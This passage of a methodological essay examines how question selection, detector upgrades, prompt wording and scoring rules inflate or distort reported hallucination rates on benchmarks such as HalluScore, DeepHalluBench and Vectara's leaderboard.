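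$$\frac{826 \times \frac{2}{17} + 327 \times 1}{1153} \approx 36.8\%$$

The real figure was probably much lower. If the 327 questions were about as hard as the final set, the average over the 1,153 was between 16% and 25%. Selecting old questions and writing similar new ones would then have at least doubled the rate.

Alansari and Luqman describe the selection, even in the abstract, but don't list it among the paper's limitations. The limitations they list are the set's moderate size, its focus on Arab culture and the single prompt, all of which probably affect the headline rates less than the selection does.

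Alansari and Luqman also take the results as a sign that general tests can overestimate a model's reliability. In their earlier Arabic test, the Saudi model Allam had performed about as well as GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, but on HalluScore it hallucinated on 69% of questions, compared with 41% for GPT-4o and 58% for DeepSeek R1. Their interpretation may be right, but the way HalluScore's questions were selected makes it doubtful. The earlier test may have been closer to what users ask, and HalluScore may overstate Allam's weakness. Deciding between these explanations would require a sample of real questions.

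### Screening with models outside the test

Zhan and colleagues avoided the most obvious unfairness in their test set, DeepHalluBench, by not testing the agents they had used to screen tasks. The set is for deep research agents, which plan a search, read web pages and write a report. They first ran two open-source agents, gpt-researcher and MiroThinker, on 322 candidate tasks from three existing benchmarks. They gave each run a hallucination score that combined unsupported claims, ignored evidence, neglected instructions and errors built on earlier errors. They kept the 25 tasks with the highest average score from each benchmark, and then tested six other agents, including ones from Google, OpenAI and Perplexity.

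None of the six agents was tested on tasks selected for its own failures, but their rates can still be too high. The rates rise to the extent that the six struggle with the same tasks as the two screening agents. Zhan and colleagues argue that the six do, and say the tasks were chosen to expose failures that agents share. They don't report how the six did on the 247 rejected tasks, so the size of the increase is unknown.

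Selection also changed the mix of subjects. Zhan and colleagues kept 23% of the candidates overall, but 75% of those on geography and the environment and relatively few of those on science and technology. They infer, plausibly, that agents struggle with niche topics, but there were few geography candidates, so a handful of tasks could have produced the 75%. Because of the quotas, each task was also compared only with others from the same benchmark, so a subject's share depends partly on which benchmark its tasks came from.

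The last 25 tasks in DeepHalluBench have no answer. Zhan and colleagues made them by changing a detail, such as a date, in an answerable question so that nothing satisfies all the conditions. Salesforce's agent scored highest on the 50 short-answer questions, with 40% correct, because it rejected 80% of the unanswerable ones. It got none of the 25 answerable questions right, and OpenAI's agent did best on those, with 28%. An agent that replied "no answer" to everything would have scored 50%, more than any of the six agents tested.

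Zhan and colleagues call DeepHalluBench a "stress-test" and acknowledge that different screening agents might have selected different tasks. Older sets came with less warning. *The Dawn After the Dark* (2024) introduced HaluEval 2.0, which also favors questions likely to cause hallucinations, and used it to study where hallucinations come from and which remedies reduce them. Such a set is well suited to comparing remedies, but people also cite its rates as measures of how often models hallucinate. Bang and colleagues caution that it may overstate how often they do.

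### When selection changes the ranking

Builders usually defend these sets by saying that they are meant to find weaknesses or rank models, not to estimate hallucination rates in everyday use. This defense is convincing for finding weaknesses, because a tester who wants to know how a chatbot fails should use questions it gets wrong. Whether the sets can rank models depends on the covariance in the formula above, because selection can change the order of the models if it raises some models' rates more than others'.

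A case from image recognition shows that a selection effect can be large and still leave the ranking of models mostly intact. In 2019, Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, and found that models scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new photographs, though in nearly the same order. They had tried to match the difficulty of the old photographs by asking people whether each picture fit its label. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom et al., 2020) showed that much of the drop was regression to the mean. Only a few people had judged each picture, so some of the new pictures had passed by luck and were less clear than they seemed. This bias accounted for all but 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop. However, people had selected the photographs, so no model had a special disadvantage.

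The results are worse when a model does the selecting. Phang, Chen and colleagues ran the most thorough test of this in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). They filtered four sets of questions about language and common sense separately with each of 18 models. For each model, they trained many simple classifiers on its internal representation of the text, removed the questions that most of these classifiers got right, and repeated the process until few new questions dropped out. They then ranked all 18 models on every filtered set.

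The models' ranking depended on which model had done the filtering. A model usually fell several places on a test filtered with the same underlying model and never rose, though the weakest models had no room to fall. Filtering with stronger models made the tests harder for almost every model. On one set, where most models had scored 80% to 90%, none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model.

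Part of this instability is noise. As Phang and colleagues point out, when all the models score between 35% and 45%, a few questions can move a model several places in the ranking. On the two sets where scores stayed further apart, stronger models still tended to rank higher. The models were also small, predated the chatbot era, and chose between fixed answers, so the size of the effect may be different today.

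HalluScore contains more recent evidence that related models share their failures. Alansari and Luqman took the questions on which either Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 hallucinated, and found that both did on 62% of them. If the two models' errors had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 21%. Given their overall rates, this means that Sonnet hallucinated on about 79% of the questions that Opus failed, compared with 36% of the whole set. A test set built only from Opus's failures would therefore have more than doubled Sonnet's rate. GPT-5's overlap with most other models was lower, often below 35%. If its overlap with Opus had been 35%, GPT-5 would have hallucinated on 46% of Opus's failures, compared with 25% of the whole set. Its lead over Sonnet would have grown from 11 points to 33 because only Sonnet is related to Opus.

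Rankings from these test sets are most trustworthy when the screening model is not ranked, no ranked model is much more closely related to it than the others are, and the ranked models' scores are far apart. DeepHalluBench meets the first condition. HalluScore screens with every model it ranks, which spreads the disadvantage of screening across them all, although the weakest models probably gave most of the wrong answers that kept questions in the set.

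### Faulty questions survive the screen

Phang and colleagues also found that the stronger the screening model, the less people agreed on the answers to the questions that remained. They measured this on two of the sets, in which five people had labeled each question. Some of the remaining questions may be truly hard, while others may be ambiguous or mislabeled. Using several screening models wouldn't solve this, because the pattern held for all of them.

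The problem gets worse as models improve. Suppose that 3% of the reference answers are wrong, which was OpenAI's estimate for SimpleQA, and that a model always appears to fail on these. If it also hallucinates on 10% of the sound questions, faulty ones will make up

$$\frac{0.03}{0.03 + 0.97 \times 0.10} \approx 24\%$$

of those it fails. If it hallucinates on only 2% of the sound questions, the share rises to 61%. A builder who screens with one of today's best models could end up with a test made mostly of mistakes in the answer key, on which a better model would score no better. Rechecking every surviving question is therefore much more important than it was in 2021. Even then, outside checkers disagreed with 6% to 7% of TruthfulQA's reference answers, although Lin and colleagues suspect that some of the mistakes were the checkers' own.

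### Using the rejected questions

Builders who keep only the questions a model got wrong have usually already measured that model's hallucination rate on all the candidate questions. Readers can't recover this rate from the finished test set, but the builders can report it in one sentence. In the example with 1,000 candidates, the screening model hallucinated on 300, so its rate before selection was 30%.

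For models that were not part of the screen, a builder can test a random sample of the rejected questions and weight the two results by the number of candidates in each group. The screening model itself shows that this works. On a rerun it would hallucinate on 43% of the 300 kept questions and 24% of the 700 rejected ones, which gives

$$0.3 \times 43.3\% + 0.7 \times 24.3\% = 30\%$$

Researchers can still use the hard questions to study failures. The corrected rate applies only to the original candidate questions, so if the builder wrote those to be difficult, it will still be higher than the rate in everyday use.

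Alansari and Luqman could publish such rates without new labeling, since they judged all 17 models on all 1,153 questions before dropping any. Zhan and colleagues would have to run their six agents on some of the 247 rejected tasks. Even 25 tasks would give a first indication of how much the selection raised the scores.

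## Vectara's leaderboard: what new source documents did to the rates

Most of the test sets so far test models' knowledge. Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations, instead gives each model a document to summarize. A second model, the detector, then checks the summary for claims that the document doesn't support. Nobody has to write reference answers, so testing a new model takes little work.

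In November 2025, Vectara replaced its roughly 1,000 short documents with more than 7,700 longer and more varied ones, and several leading models' hallucination rates more than doubled. The new documents are probably harder, but Vectara also changed the prompt and apparently the detector, so the documents may account for only part of the rise.

### A thousand short documents

The August 2025 version of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* lists well over 100 models, with hallucination rates from 0.6% to 29.9%. The source documents came mainly from a collection of CNN and Daily Mail articles. Their median length was about 217 words, according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025), a paper partly by Vectara staff. A few were meant to confuse the model, such as passages described in *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024)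 that mix facts about two unrelated people in the same profession.

The detector, called HHEM, gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

The denominator of the rates is less clear. Vectara describes them as covering the 831 documents that every model summarized, but some of the published rates are impossible with 831 documents. GPT-4o's rate is 1.5%, for example, but 12 hallucinations in 831 would round to 1.4% and 13 to 1.6%. Perhaps Vectara wrote the description for an early version of the leaderboard and later scored each model on whichever documents that model had summarized.

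By 2025 the leading models had very similar hallucination rates. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort ranked 13th at 1.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ranked 44th at 2.9%, a difference of 15 summaries in a set of 1,000 documents.

Journalists relied on even smaller gaps. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* compared a rate of 1.4% for GPT-5 with 1.49% for GPT-4o, a difference of about one summary in a thousand. The headline also called Grok "the king of making stuff up" because Grok 4 had a rate of 4.8%, although GPT-5 with minimal reasoning had a rate of 4.9%.

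### The replacement

Vectara gave this clustering as one reason for building a new set. It also wanted documents more like those its business customers use, and longer ones, since newer models can read more at once. The new articles are up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long and cover ten subjects, including law, medicine, finance and sports. About half have low complexity, such as a personal essay about panic attacks, and half have high complexity, such as a manual explaining how an electronic device starts up.

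The table compares the August rates with those in Vectara's November announcement. For several models, Vectara said only that the new rate was above 10%, so those ratios are minimums. It did not specify GPT-5's reasoning effort or the version of DeepSeek R1, so the table lists both August entries for each model.

| Model | August 2025 | November 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% | 1.1 |
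| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | over 10% | over 4 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 1.4% | over 10% | over 7 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 4.9% | over 10% | over 2 |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | over 10% | over 2 |
| DeepSeek R1, original | 14.3% | over 10% | over 0.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 7.7% | over 10% | over 1.3 |

Secondhand reports give new rates of about 5.6% for GPT-4.1, up from 2.0% in August, and about 11.8% for Claude Opus 4.1, up from 4.2%. If those reports are right, both rates rose about 2.8-fold.

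The models' ranking changed too. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite went from 44th to first, although some of the old leaders may be missing because Vectara dropped models it considered no longer widely used. The clearest reversal involves OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose rate was slightly lower than Flash-Lite's in August and at least three times Flash-Lite's in November. Sampling error can't explain this, since it is only about 0.4 percentage points either way for a rate of 3.3% on 7,700 articles.

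One model's rate barely changed on the new test, while others more than quadrupled. If the test were simply harder, one would expect the rates to rise by roughly similar factors. Vectara points out that many of the models above 10% are reasoning models, and that the new Gemini 3 Pro, which reasons very well, had a rate of 13.6%. On the old test, more reasoning sometimes lowered the rate, as it did for GPT-5. Reasoning models may do worse on long documents, or they may draw inferences that the new prompt forbids and the detector flags. The two explanations would have different implications for someone choosing a model.

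### A prompt with a way out

The old prompt called for a concise summary covering the "core pieces of information". The new one prohibits inferences, limits the summary to 20% of the original's length, and includes a sentence for the model to use if it declines because the text is unreadable or insufficient.

The length limit could push rates in either direction. GPT-4.1's summaries of the old documents averaged 72 words. The new prompt would allow only 43 words for a 217-word document, but up to 1,000 for a 5,000-word article. By the same calculation as for Westlaw's long answers, which assumes a constant error rate per word, a model that hallucinates in 2% of its 72-word summaries will hallucinate in

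$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{200/72} \approx 5.5\%$$

of its 200-word summaries. The rate would nearly triple without any single sentence becoming less reliable.

Declining to summarize articles can lower a model's hallucination rate, because Vectara counts only the articles the model summarizes. Suppose a model would hallucinate on 10% of all articles. If it declines half of those, or 5% of the total, its rate falls to 5 in 95, or 5.3%. Vectara acknowledges this problem and publishes each model's answer rate. Its chart of the top 25 also leaves out models that answered less than 95% of the time, but a model exactly at that limit could still nearly halve its rate, as in this example.

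A smaller complication is that the detector may score refusals as summaries. Tamber and colleagues report that the old leaderboard counted responses of five words or fewer as refusals. The new prompt's sentence for declining has seven words, so the rule would miss it unless Vectara updated it.

### A different detector

The August leaderboard used HHEM 2.1. According to *hallucination-leaderboard*, a guide to the project by the software agency DEV.co, the detector for the new articles is HHEM 2.3.

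An earlier upgrade shows how much the detector can affect the rates. In November 2023, Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* used the first version of HHEM. The four models below have identical answer rates and average summary lengths in the November 2023 and August 2025 tables, so Vectara almost certainly rescored the same summaries.

| Model | Rate with HHEM-1.0 | Rate with HHEM-2.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
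| GPT-4 | 3.0% | 1.8% | 0.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.5% | 1.9% | 0.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 5.1% | 5.9% | 1.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.6% | 11.3% | 2.0 |

The new detector nearly halved the rates of the two OpenAI models and doubled that of Llama 2 7B, whose rate went from about twice GPT-4's to six times GPT-4's. The later rates may well be more accurate, since Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* presents the new version as an improvement. Still, anyone who compared the two tables without knowing that the detector had changed would have thought that GPT-4 had improved and Llama had become worse.

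The measured rate *m* depends on the true rate *r*, the share *s* of hallucinations that the detector catches, and the share *f* of sound summaries that it wrongly flags:

$$m = rs + (1 - r)f$$

Vectara's *Hallucination detection commercial vs open source a deep dive* compares detectors on RAGTruth, a collection of model answers labeled by people. On RAGTruth's summaries, HHEM-2.3 caught at least 76% of hallucinations at every document length, while the open-source HHEM-2.1 caught at most 38%. If 5% of summaries contained hallucinations and neither detector raised false alarms, the measured rate would be at least 3.8% with HHEM-2.3 and at most 1.9% with the open-source HHEM-2.1.

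If the old leaderboard used the open-source edition of its detector, changing the detector could by itself have doubled the hallucination rates. Tamber and colleagues write that the leaderboard used this edition, but Vectara says it used the commercial one, for which the difference may be smaller.

### How much the documents matter

Vectara used the same prompt and detector for every article in the new set, so comparisons within that set are the best evidence that the documents matter. It found higher hallucination rates on complex articles than on simple ones, generally higher rates on longer articles, and differences by subject. The overall rate therefore depends on the mix of articles, much as the rates in the legal study depended on the mix of query types.

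This doesn't show which property of the articles raised the rates. Legal and technical texts may be both longer and more complex than sports news. Longer articles also allow longer summaries, and the detector may make more mistakes on them. Vectara lists the set's larger size as another reason for the higher rates, but more documents of the same kind would not raise the rate on average.

Separating the causes would require testing the same models with every combination of old and new documents, prompts, and detectors. That makes eight combinations but only four sets of summaries, because both detectors can score each set. With the 1,000 old documents and a random 1,000 of the new ones, each model would write 4,000 summaries.

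An invented example shows why all the combinations are needed. Suppose a model's true hallucination rate is 3% on the old documents and 6% on the new ones. Suppose also that the old detector catches 40% of hallucinations, the new one catches 80%, and neither raises false alarms.

| | Old detector | New detector |
|---|---|---|
| Old documents | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| New documents | 2.4% | 4.8% |

The measured rate quadruples from 1.2% to 4.8%, with the new documents and the new detector each doubling it. Someone who saw only those two rates might attribute the entire increase to the documents. The documents add 1.2 points under the old detector and 2.4 under the new one, so their effect in percentage points depends on the detector.

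The experiment would explain why the measured rate rose, but not which detector is closer to the truth. To find that out, people would have to label a random sample of the summaries, including ones that neither detector flagged.

Outsiders could do part of this by trying both prompts on the old documents. Vectara has published the old data and a revised version on Hugging Face, and the open-source detector is available too. Outsiders can't run the rest without Vectara's help, because the new articles are private.

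Vectara has a commercial interest in the results. Its announcement ends by recommending its detector and its Hallucination Corrector to readers who need fewer hallucinations, and high rates make such products more attractive. One of its own models, Mockingbird-2-Echo, ranked fifth in August with a rate of 0.9%, as judged by Vectara's detector. These interests are a reason to want the comparison published, but they don't show that Vectara chose the new documents to raise the rates, and the clustering was a good reason to replace the old ones.

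The leaderboard is still active. DEV.co says it was last updated on May 11, 2026, and compares more than 100 models on the same private collection of over 7,700 articles.

### Summaries that detectors disagreed about

*FaithBench* used people to label some of the old leaderboard's summaries. Bao and colleagues, most of them from Vectara, ran five detectors on summaries by ten models. They kept articles where the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries, then removed those with garbled text or unfamiliar sports terms. This left 66 articles, although the published percentages are consistent only with 61.

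GPT-4o had the lowest rate of unwanted hallucinations, at 39%, and Cohere's Command-R had the highest, at 74%. On the leaderboard, GPT-4o's rate was 1.5%.

Most of this gap probably comes from the selection. Suppose that of 1,000 summaries, 950 are clearly sound, 10 are obviously hallucinated, and the detectors disagree about the other 40, half of which are hallucinated. The true rate is then 3%, but the rate among the disputed summaries is 50%. The selection drops the obvious hallucinations too, so it isn't selection on failure, but it drops far more sound summaries. Bao and colleagues sensibly chose disputed summaries so that experts would spend their time on the cases that software can't settle. They also warn that the rates and rankings may not hold for summaries in general.

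The labels suggest that the old detector missed some hallucinations. GPT-4o's 39% is 24 summaries, while its 1.5% on the whole leaderboard is about 15 in 1,000. If both figures refer to the same summaries, the detector missed at least nine hallucinations, and GPT-4o's rate would be at least 2.4% even if all its other summaries were flawless. However, *FaithBench* used the most severe label that any annotator gave, and a majority vote might have found fewer hallucinations.

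The definition of hallucination also affected the ranking. Bao and colleagues labeled some hallucinations "benign" because they added something true or reasonable that was not in the article. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth when only unwanted hallucinations counted, but tied for seventh when benign and questionable ones counted too.

The detectors did little better than chance on *FaithBench*. HHEM-2.1 scored 56% on balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on hallucinated and on sound summaries). The low scores are partly a result of how the summaries were selected. When five detectors disagree about a summary, at least one of them is wrong, so they can't all do well on a set made mostly of such cases. Tamber and colleagues note that the detectors used for the selection may be at a particular disadvantage.

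They built a better judge, FaithJudge, by showing a language model other summaries of the same article with the human labels attached. Its balanced accuracy was 84%, compared with 69% for the best model without such examples. It still flagged 27 of 203 sound summaries, or 13%. At that rate of false alarms, a model that hallucinated on 2% of documents would have a measured rate of about 15%. Ordinary summaries should cause fewer false alarms than these difficult ones. However, FaithJudge needs articles whose summaries people have already labeled, which limits the choice of documents.

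A copy of the FaithJudge results on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, shows how much a few difficult articles can raise a model's overall rate. GPT-4.1 hallucinated on 26 of 72 items that appear to be the *FaithBench* articles, or 36%. Its rates on three other groups of items were 11%, 4% and 8%. Its overall rate was 11.9%, and without those 72 items it would have been 8.0%.

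## Rewording the prompt: experiments with large and small effects

Vectara changed its prompt and its documents together, so its results don't show the effect of the prompt alone. Other researchers have changed only the wording of the prompt. In some of these experiments the measured rate changed by less than one percentage point, and in one it changed by 70.

Much of this difference depends on whether the new wording changes the task. "What is the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for an adult?" and "How much paracetamol can an adult take in a day?" have the same right answer. "Why did the maximum dose double last year?" has a false premise, and the right response is to reject it. Asking for a very short answer, demanding confidence or inviting "I don't know" also changes the task, because it changes which responses are acceptable. The legal study changed the task in this way when it instructed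 GPT-4 not to hedge.

Some rewordings are hard to classify. A translation keeps the meaning, but NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and tracks online falsehoods, found that 11 chatbots repeated the same 10 false claims more often in Mandarin than in English, where the rate was 24%. NewsGuard attributes the gap to the sources chatbots rely on in each language.

### Three prompts for 1,004 papers

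Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, gave language models the title and year of academic papers and asked who wrote them. To test whether the wording mattered, they gave DeepSeek-R1 three versions of the prompt for each of 1,004 papers. The baseline was businesslike, the second stressed care and accuracy, and the third told the model to act as a seasoned expert. All three had the same task and worked examples.

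The researchers pooled the model's names with the real authors and calculated the share that appeared on only one of the two lists, so the score counts missing authors as well as invented ones. The score averaged 86.4% with the baseline prompt, 86.2% with the careful version and 86.8% with the expert version. Of the names the model gave, 83.5%, 83.6% and 84.5% were invented, respectively. The study's main finding, that models do worse on rarely cited papers, also held with all three prompts. The rank correlation between citations and errors was −0.45 with the baseline and −0.47 with each alternative, a difference well within sampling error.

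The choice of papers affected scores far more than the choice of prompt did. In the full test of 9,108 papers, DeepSeek-R1 scored above 98% on papers with at most two citations and 36% on the most cited ones.

This is good evidence that the tone of the instructions hardly affects the average on this task, at least for one model. None of the three prompts let the model say it didn't know, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the rates too high for assistants that can decline. An average can also stay the same while individual answers change, if improvements and new errors cancel out.

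### Paraphrases that rescue a wrong answer

Individual answers do change when a question is reworded. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, questions from SimpleQA and TriviaQA. They then asked each question in up to 30 paraphrases, which they had checked for changes of meaning and for hints. They also varied the instructions and the randomness of the models' answers.

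With ten paraphrases, a model answered correctly under at least one condition on 62% of the questions it had first failed. On another 36%, it never answered correctly and never expressed doubt. On the remaining 2%, it never answered correctly but expressed doubt at least once. A wrong answer to one wording is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't know the fact.

The 62% is easy to overinterpret, though, because a single success is enough. Ten paraphrases, three instructions and five randomness settings make 150 combinations. If a model had only a 1% chance of guessing right each time, and the attempts were independent, it would succeed at least once on

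$$1 - 0.99^{150} \approx 78\%$$

of questions. Real attempts are not independent, and Kim and colleagues found that their classification was fairly stable after about ten paraphrases. Still, the questions that came right did so rarely. The median share of paraphrases with a correct answer was 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama, so the usual answer to such a question was still wrong.

Kim and colleagues also classified only the initial failures. A model would presumably fail some of the questions it first got right if they were paraphrased, so the 62% doesn't imply that rewording lowers the overall rate. Rewording can have a large effect on a single question while barely changing the average over a thousand.

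Kim and colleagues found a larger effect when they added an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain. The share of failures that were always wrong and always confident fell from 36% to 4%, and the share with some expression of doubt rose from 2% to 32%. A single "I don't know" under any condition was enough to reclassify a question, so a model could still have given confident wrong answers to most versions of it.

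Few researchers test other wordings, even when their conclusions require it. Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 papers on hallucination from five major conferences. About 14 concluded that models needed external knowledge, and about 10 of those did not test whether the errors would disappear under another phrasing, instruction or randomness setting.

### Brief answers and confident users

The best evidence on requests for brevity comes from Giskard, a company that sells testing for AI systems. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on 876 items drawn mainly from satirical articles and joke posts. One question asks which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if a certain party wins an election. A model fails if it presents the joke as fact.

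The prompt asked for a short answer on 446 items and gave a neutral instruction or none on the other 430. The researchers used several phrasings of each kind so that no single phrase could produce the result. Eleven of the 17 models did significantly worse when asked to be brief, with performance dropping by up to 20%. The other six may be affected too, because a difference of less than about 7 points could easily be chance with groups of this size.

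Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, suggests that a good rebuttal needs more room than a short answer allows. This is plausible, but "No country does" would satisfy most instructions to answer briefly. Asking for a few words may also make a model more likely to treat the question as a simple one whose answer is a name.

Brevity can reduce errors on other tasks. In the legal study and on Vectara's leaderboard, longer answers gave models more chances to make a mistake. On Phare's satirical questions, a model often only has to reject a premise, and extra words give it room to do so.

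Le Jeune and colleagues also varied how confident the user sounded by introducing dubious claims with phrases such as "Could it be true that" or "I firmly believe that". Ten of the 17 models were significantly worse at rejecting the claims when the user sounded confident, by up to 15%.

The two rewordings affected different models. All three Claude models did significantly worse when asked to be brief, but none did when the user sounded confident. GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 Max did significantly worse only when the user sounded confident. This suggests that a test builder could change the ranking of models by choosing one rewording over the other, although a significant effect is not necessarily a large one.

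Those results cover only models that don't reason before answering. Giskard added reasoning models in *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (2025) and found them better at debunking explicit claims, but no better at resisting leading questions or subtle false premises. Giskard did not report the brevity comparison again, so the effect on newer models is uncertain.

### False premises and requests for falsehoods

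NewsGuard's regular audits vary the task given to the chatbot. As described in its *AI False Claims Monitor*, NewsGuard takes ten false claims from the news and writes three prompts for each. A neutral prompt asks about the claim, a leading prompt assumes it is true and asks for details, and a malign prompt tries to get the chatbot to produce misinformation. The headline rate is the share of all 30 responses that repeat the false claim, including those that repeat it with only a caveat.

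*Mistral's Le Chat, Europe's Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods* (Blachez, 2026) used this method with ten false claims about the war in Iran. *Risky AI* (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) used 20 claims to test chatbots that answer aloud. The table combines their figures with those in The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods*. The voice bots' rates for leading prompts are calculated from the other columns.

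| Chatbot | Neutral | Leading | Malign | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le Chat, English | 10% | 60% | 80% | 50% |
| Le Chat, French | 10% | 70% | 90% | 57% |
| ChatGPT Voice | 5% | 15% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini Live | 5% | 15% | 50% | 23% |

(The Decoder gives the malign figures for ChatGPT and Gemini the other way round.)

These rates are imprecise because each wording was tested on only ten claims. Le Chat's 10% is a single response, with a 95% interval of 2% to 40%. But all three prompts cover the same claims, and at least seven of the ten produced a falsehood in English with the malign prompt but not with the neutral one, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence for a gap between the neutral and leading prompts in English is weaker.

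The headline rate of 50% depends on giving the three wordings equal weight. If 80% of users asked neutrally, 15% asked leading questions and 5% had malign aims (an invented mix), Le Chat's rate in English would be 21%. In *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard defends its leading and malign prompts against critics as "a feature, not a bug", because some real users behave this way. That is a good reason for testing all three wordings, but not for weighting them equally. Writing a false social media post on request is also a different failure from misinforming someone who wanted the truth.

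Readers can correct for the weighting only if they have the rate for each wording. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January, but its public summary does not break this figure down by prompt type. The summary of the May edition gives no rate.

A later test, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), left out the malign prompts. Working with NewsGuard, journalists put a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false narratives to six chatbots in July. The chatbots debunked the narratives about three quarters of the time, but NPR doesn't give separate results for the two wordings either. One leading question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot corrected it, so a false premise doesn't always cause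 a failure. A Google spokesperson objected that such queries are "rare". That is a fair reason not to treat the results as an everyday error rate, but NPR was testing how chatbots handle propaganda.

*Triggering Hallucinations in LLMs* (Sato, 2025) goes further by designing prompts to provoke hallucinations. One prompt asks how to build a scientific prediction method by fusing the periodic table with tarot, and a control prompt asks for a comparison of the two. OpenAI's o3 model scored the answers from 0 (factual) to 10 (pure hallucination or speculation), and answers to the fusion prompt scored significantly higher.

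Sato reports 15 scores per model for the fusion prompt, but they come from only three answers that o3 scored five times each. The 10 scores for the control come from two answers. Treating repeated scores of one answer as independent exaggerates the statistical significance. The scale also measures speculation, which the fusion prompt calls for, so the scores can't be read as hallucination rates.

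### Five harmless wordings

Wording can bias a rate even if every version is fair and equally difficult. Suppose that a chatbot has a 10% chance of hallucinating on any wording of any of the pharmacist's questions. The pharmacist tries a question, gets a correct answer, decides that the phrasing was too close to the package leaflet and rewrites it. They stop when the chatbot hallucinates, or after five versions. If the results are independent, the chatbot answers all five correctly on 0.9⁵, or 59%, of questions. The share that yield a hallucination is

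$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%$$

The pharmacist would report 41%, although a patient who asked any one version would get a falsehood 10% of the time. Each rewrite may have a sensible reason, but the pharmacist rewrites the prompt only after a correct answer. Psychologists do the same when they add participants only after a test fails to reach significance.

Real wordings are correlated, because a model that doesn't know a fact will often get it wrong however someone asks. Suppose that on a share *c* of the questions the wording makes no difference, so the chatbot gets all five versions right or all five wrong. On the rest, the results are independent. The share of questions with at least one hallucination is then

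$$c \times 10\% + (1 - c) \times 41\%$$

In this simple model, *c* is also the correlation between any two wordings.

| Correlation between wordings | At least one of five hallucinated | All five hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 16% | 8% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

The last column is the rate a developer could report by keeping, wherever possible, a wording that its model answers correctly. With a correlation of 0.5, two builders starting from the same questions and chatbot could therefore report 25% and 5%.

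Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the correlation is substantial, since most failed questions stayed wrong under most paraphrases. However, they tested two small models on difficult facts, and the correlation may be lower for a strong model that makes occasional slips. A builder can measure it by running every wording of a sample of questions.

Choosing one template for the whole test biases the measured rate much less than choosing a wording for each question, because the builder makes only one selection. If five templates all have a true rate of 10% and the builder tries each on 100 questions, the highest of five independent results would average about 13.5%. Averaging over all five versions of every question removes the bias and gives an expected rate of 10%, however correlated the results for different versions are.

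### How much comes from the scoring

Some reported sensitivity to wording may be an artefact of scoring. "4 g", "4,000 mg" and "eight 500 mg tablets" are the same dose, but a scorer that requires an exact match with "4 g" would mark two of them wrong. If one prompt tends to produce grams and another tablets, the measured hallucination rate changes even though the chatbot is equally accurate.

Some of the evidence fits this view. Kim and colleagues found that Llama gave identical text under different randomness settings only 34% of the time, but that the questions were classified the same way 85% of the time. Zhong and colleagues found that wording had little effect, using a scorer that tolerates differences such as "J. Smith" and "John Smith". On GPT-4o's answers, the scorer's error scores differed from those of a model acting as judge by only about one percentage point on average. They did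 not try a strict scorer, so their study can't show that strict scoring would have created a larger effect.

Exact matching can't explain the largest effects. Le Jeune and colleagues used a majority vote of three models as the judge and still found a drop of up to 20%. NewsGuard's analysts read the responses themselves.

The way people score answers can still change the measured effect of wording. When NPR asked about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally, Meta AI repeated the false story and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. NPR did not count this as a debunking, but a scorer who accepted any warning might have. If leading questions produce more of these mixed answers than neutral ones do, the effect of the wording will depend on the scoring rule. Researchers can check this with little extra work by scoring the same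 answers under a strict rule and a lenient one, then comparing the gap between wordings under each.

### When one wording is enough

One wording is enough when it is part of what is being measured, for example if a product sends every request to the model in a fixed format. It is usually also enough for an average over many questions, if the builder chose it before seeing any answers and the alternatives differ only in tone. Zhong and colleagues checked this on about a ninth of their papers, a precaution that takes little effort.

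Testing a single wording is not enough to show that a model lacks a particular fact, or to rank two models whose hallucination rates are a few points apart. The result also doesn't apply to users whose wording changes the task, so those wordings need separate rates.

New questions add more precision to an average than extra wordings of the same questions or repeated answers do. A pharmacist who worries that one phrase might distort the result can write five templates in advance and randomly assign one to each question.

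## Counting refusals and unclear answers: TruthfulQA and AA-Omniscience

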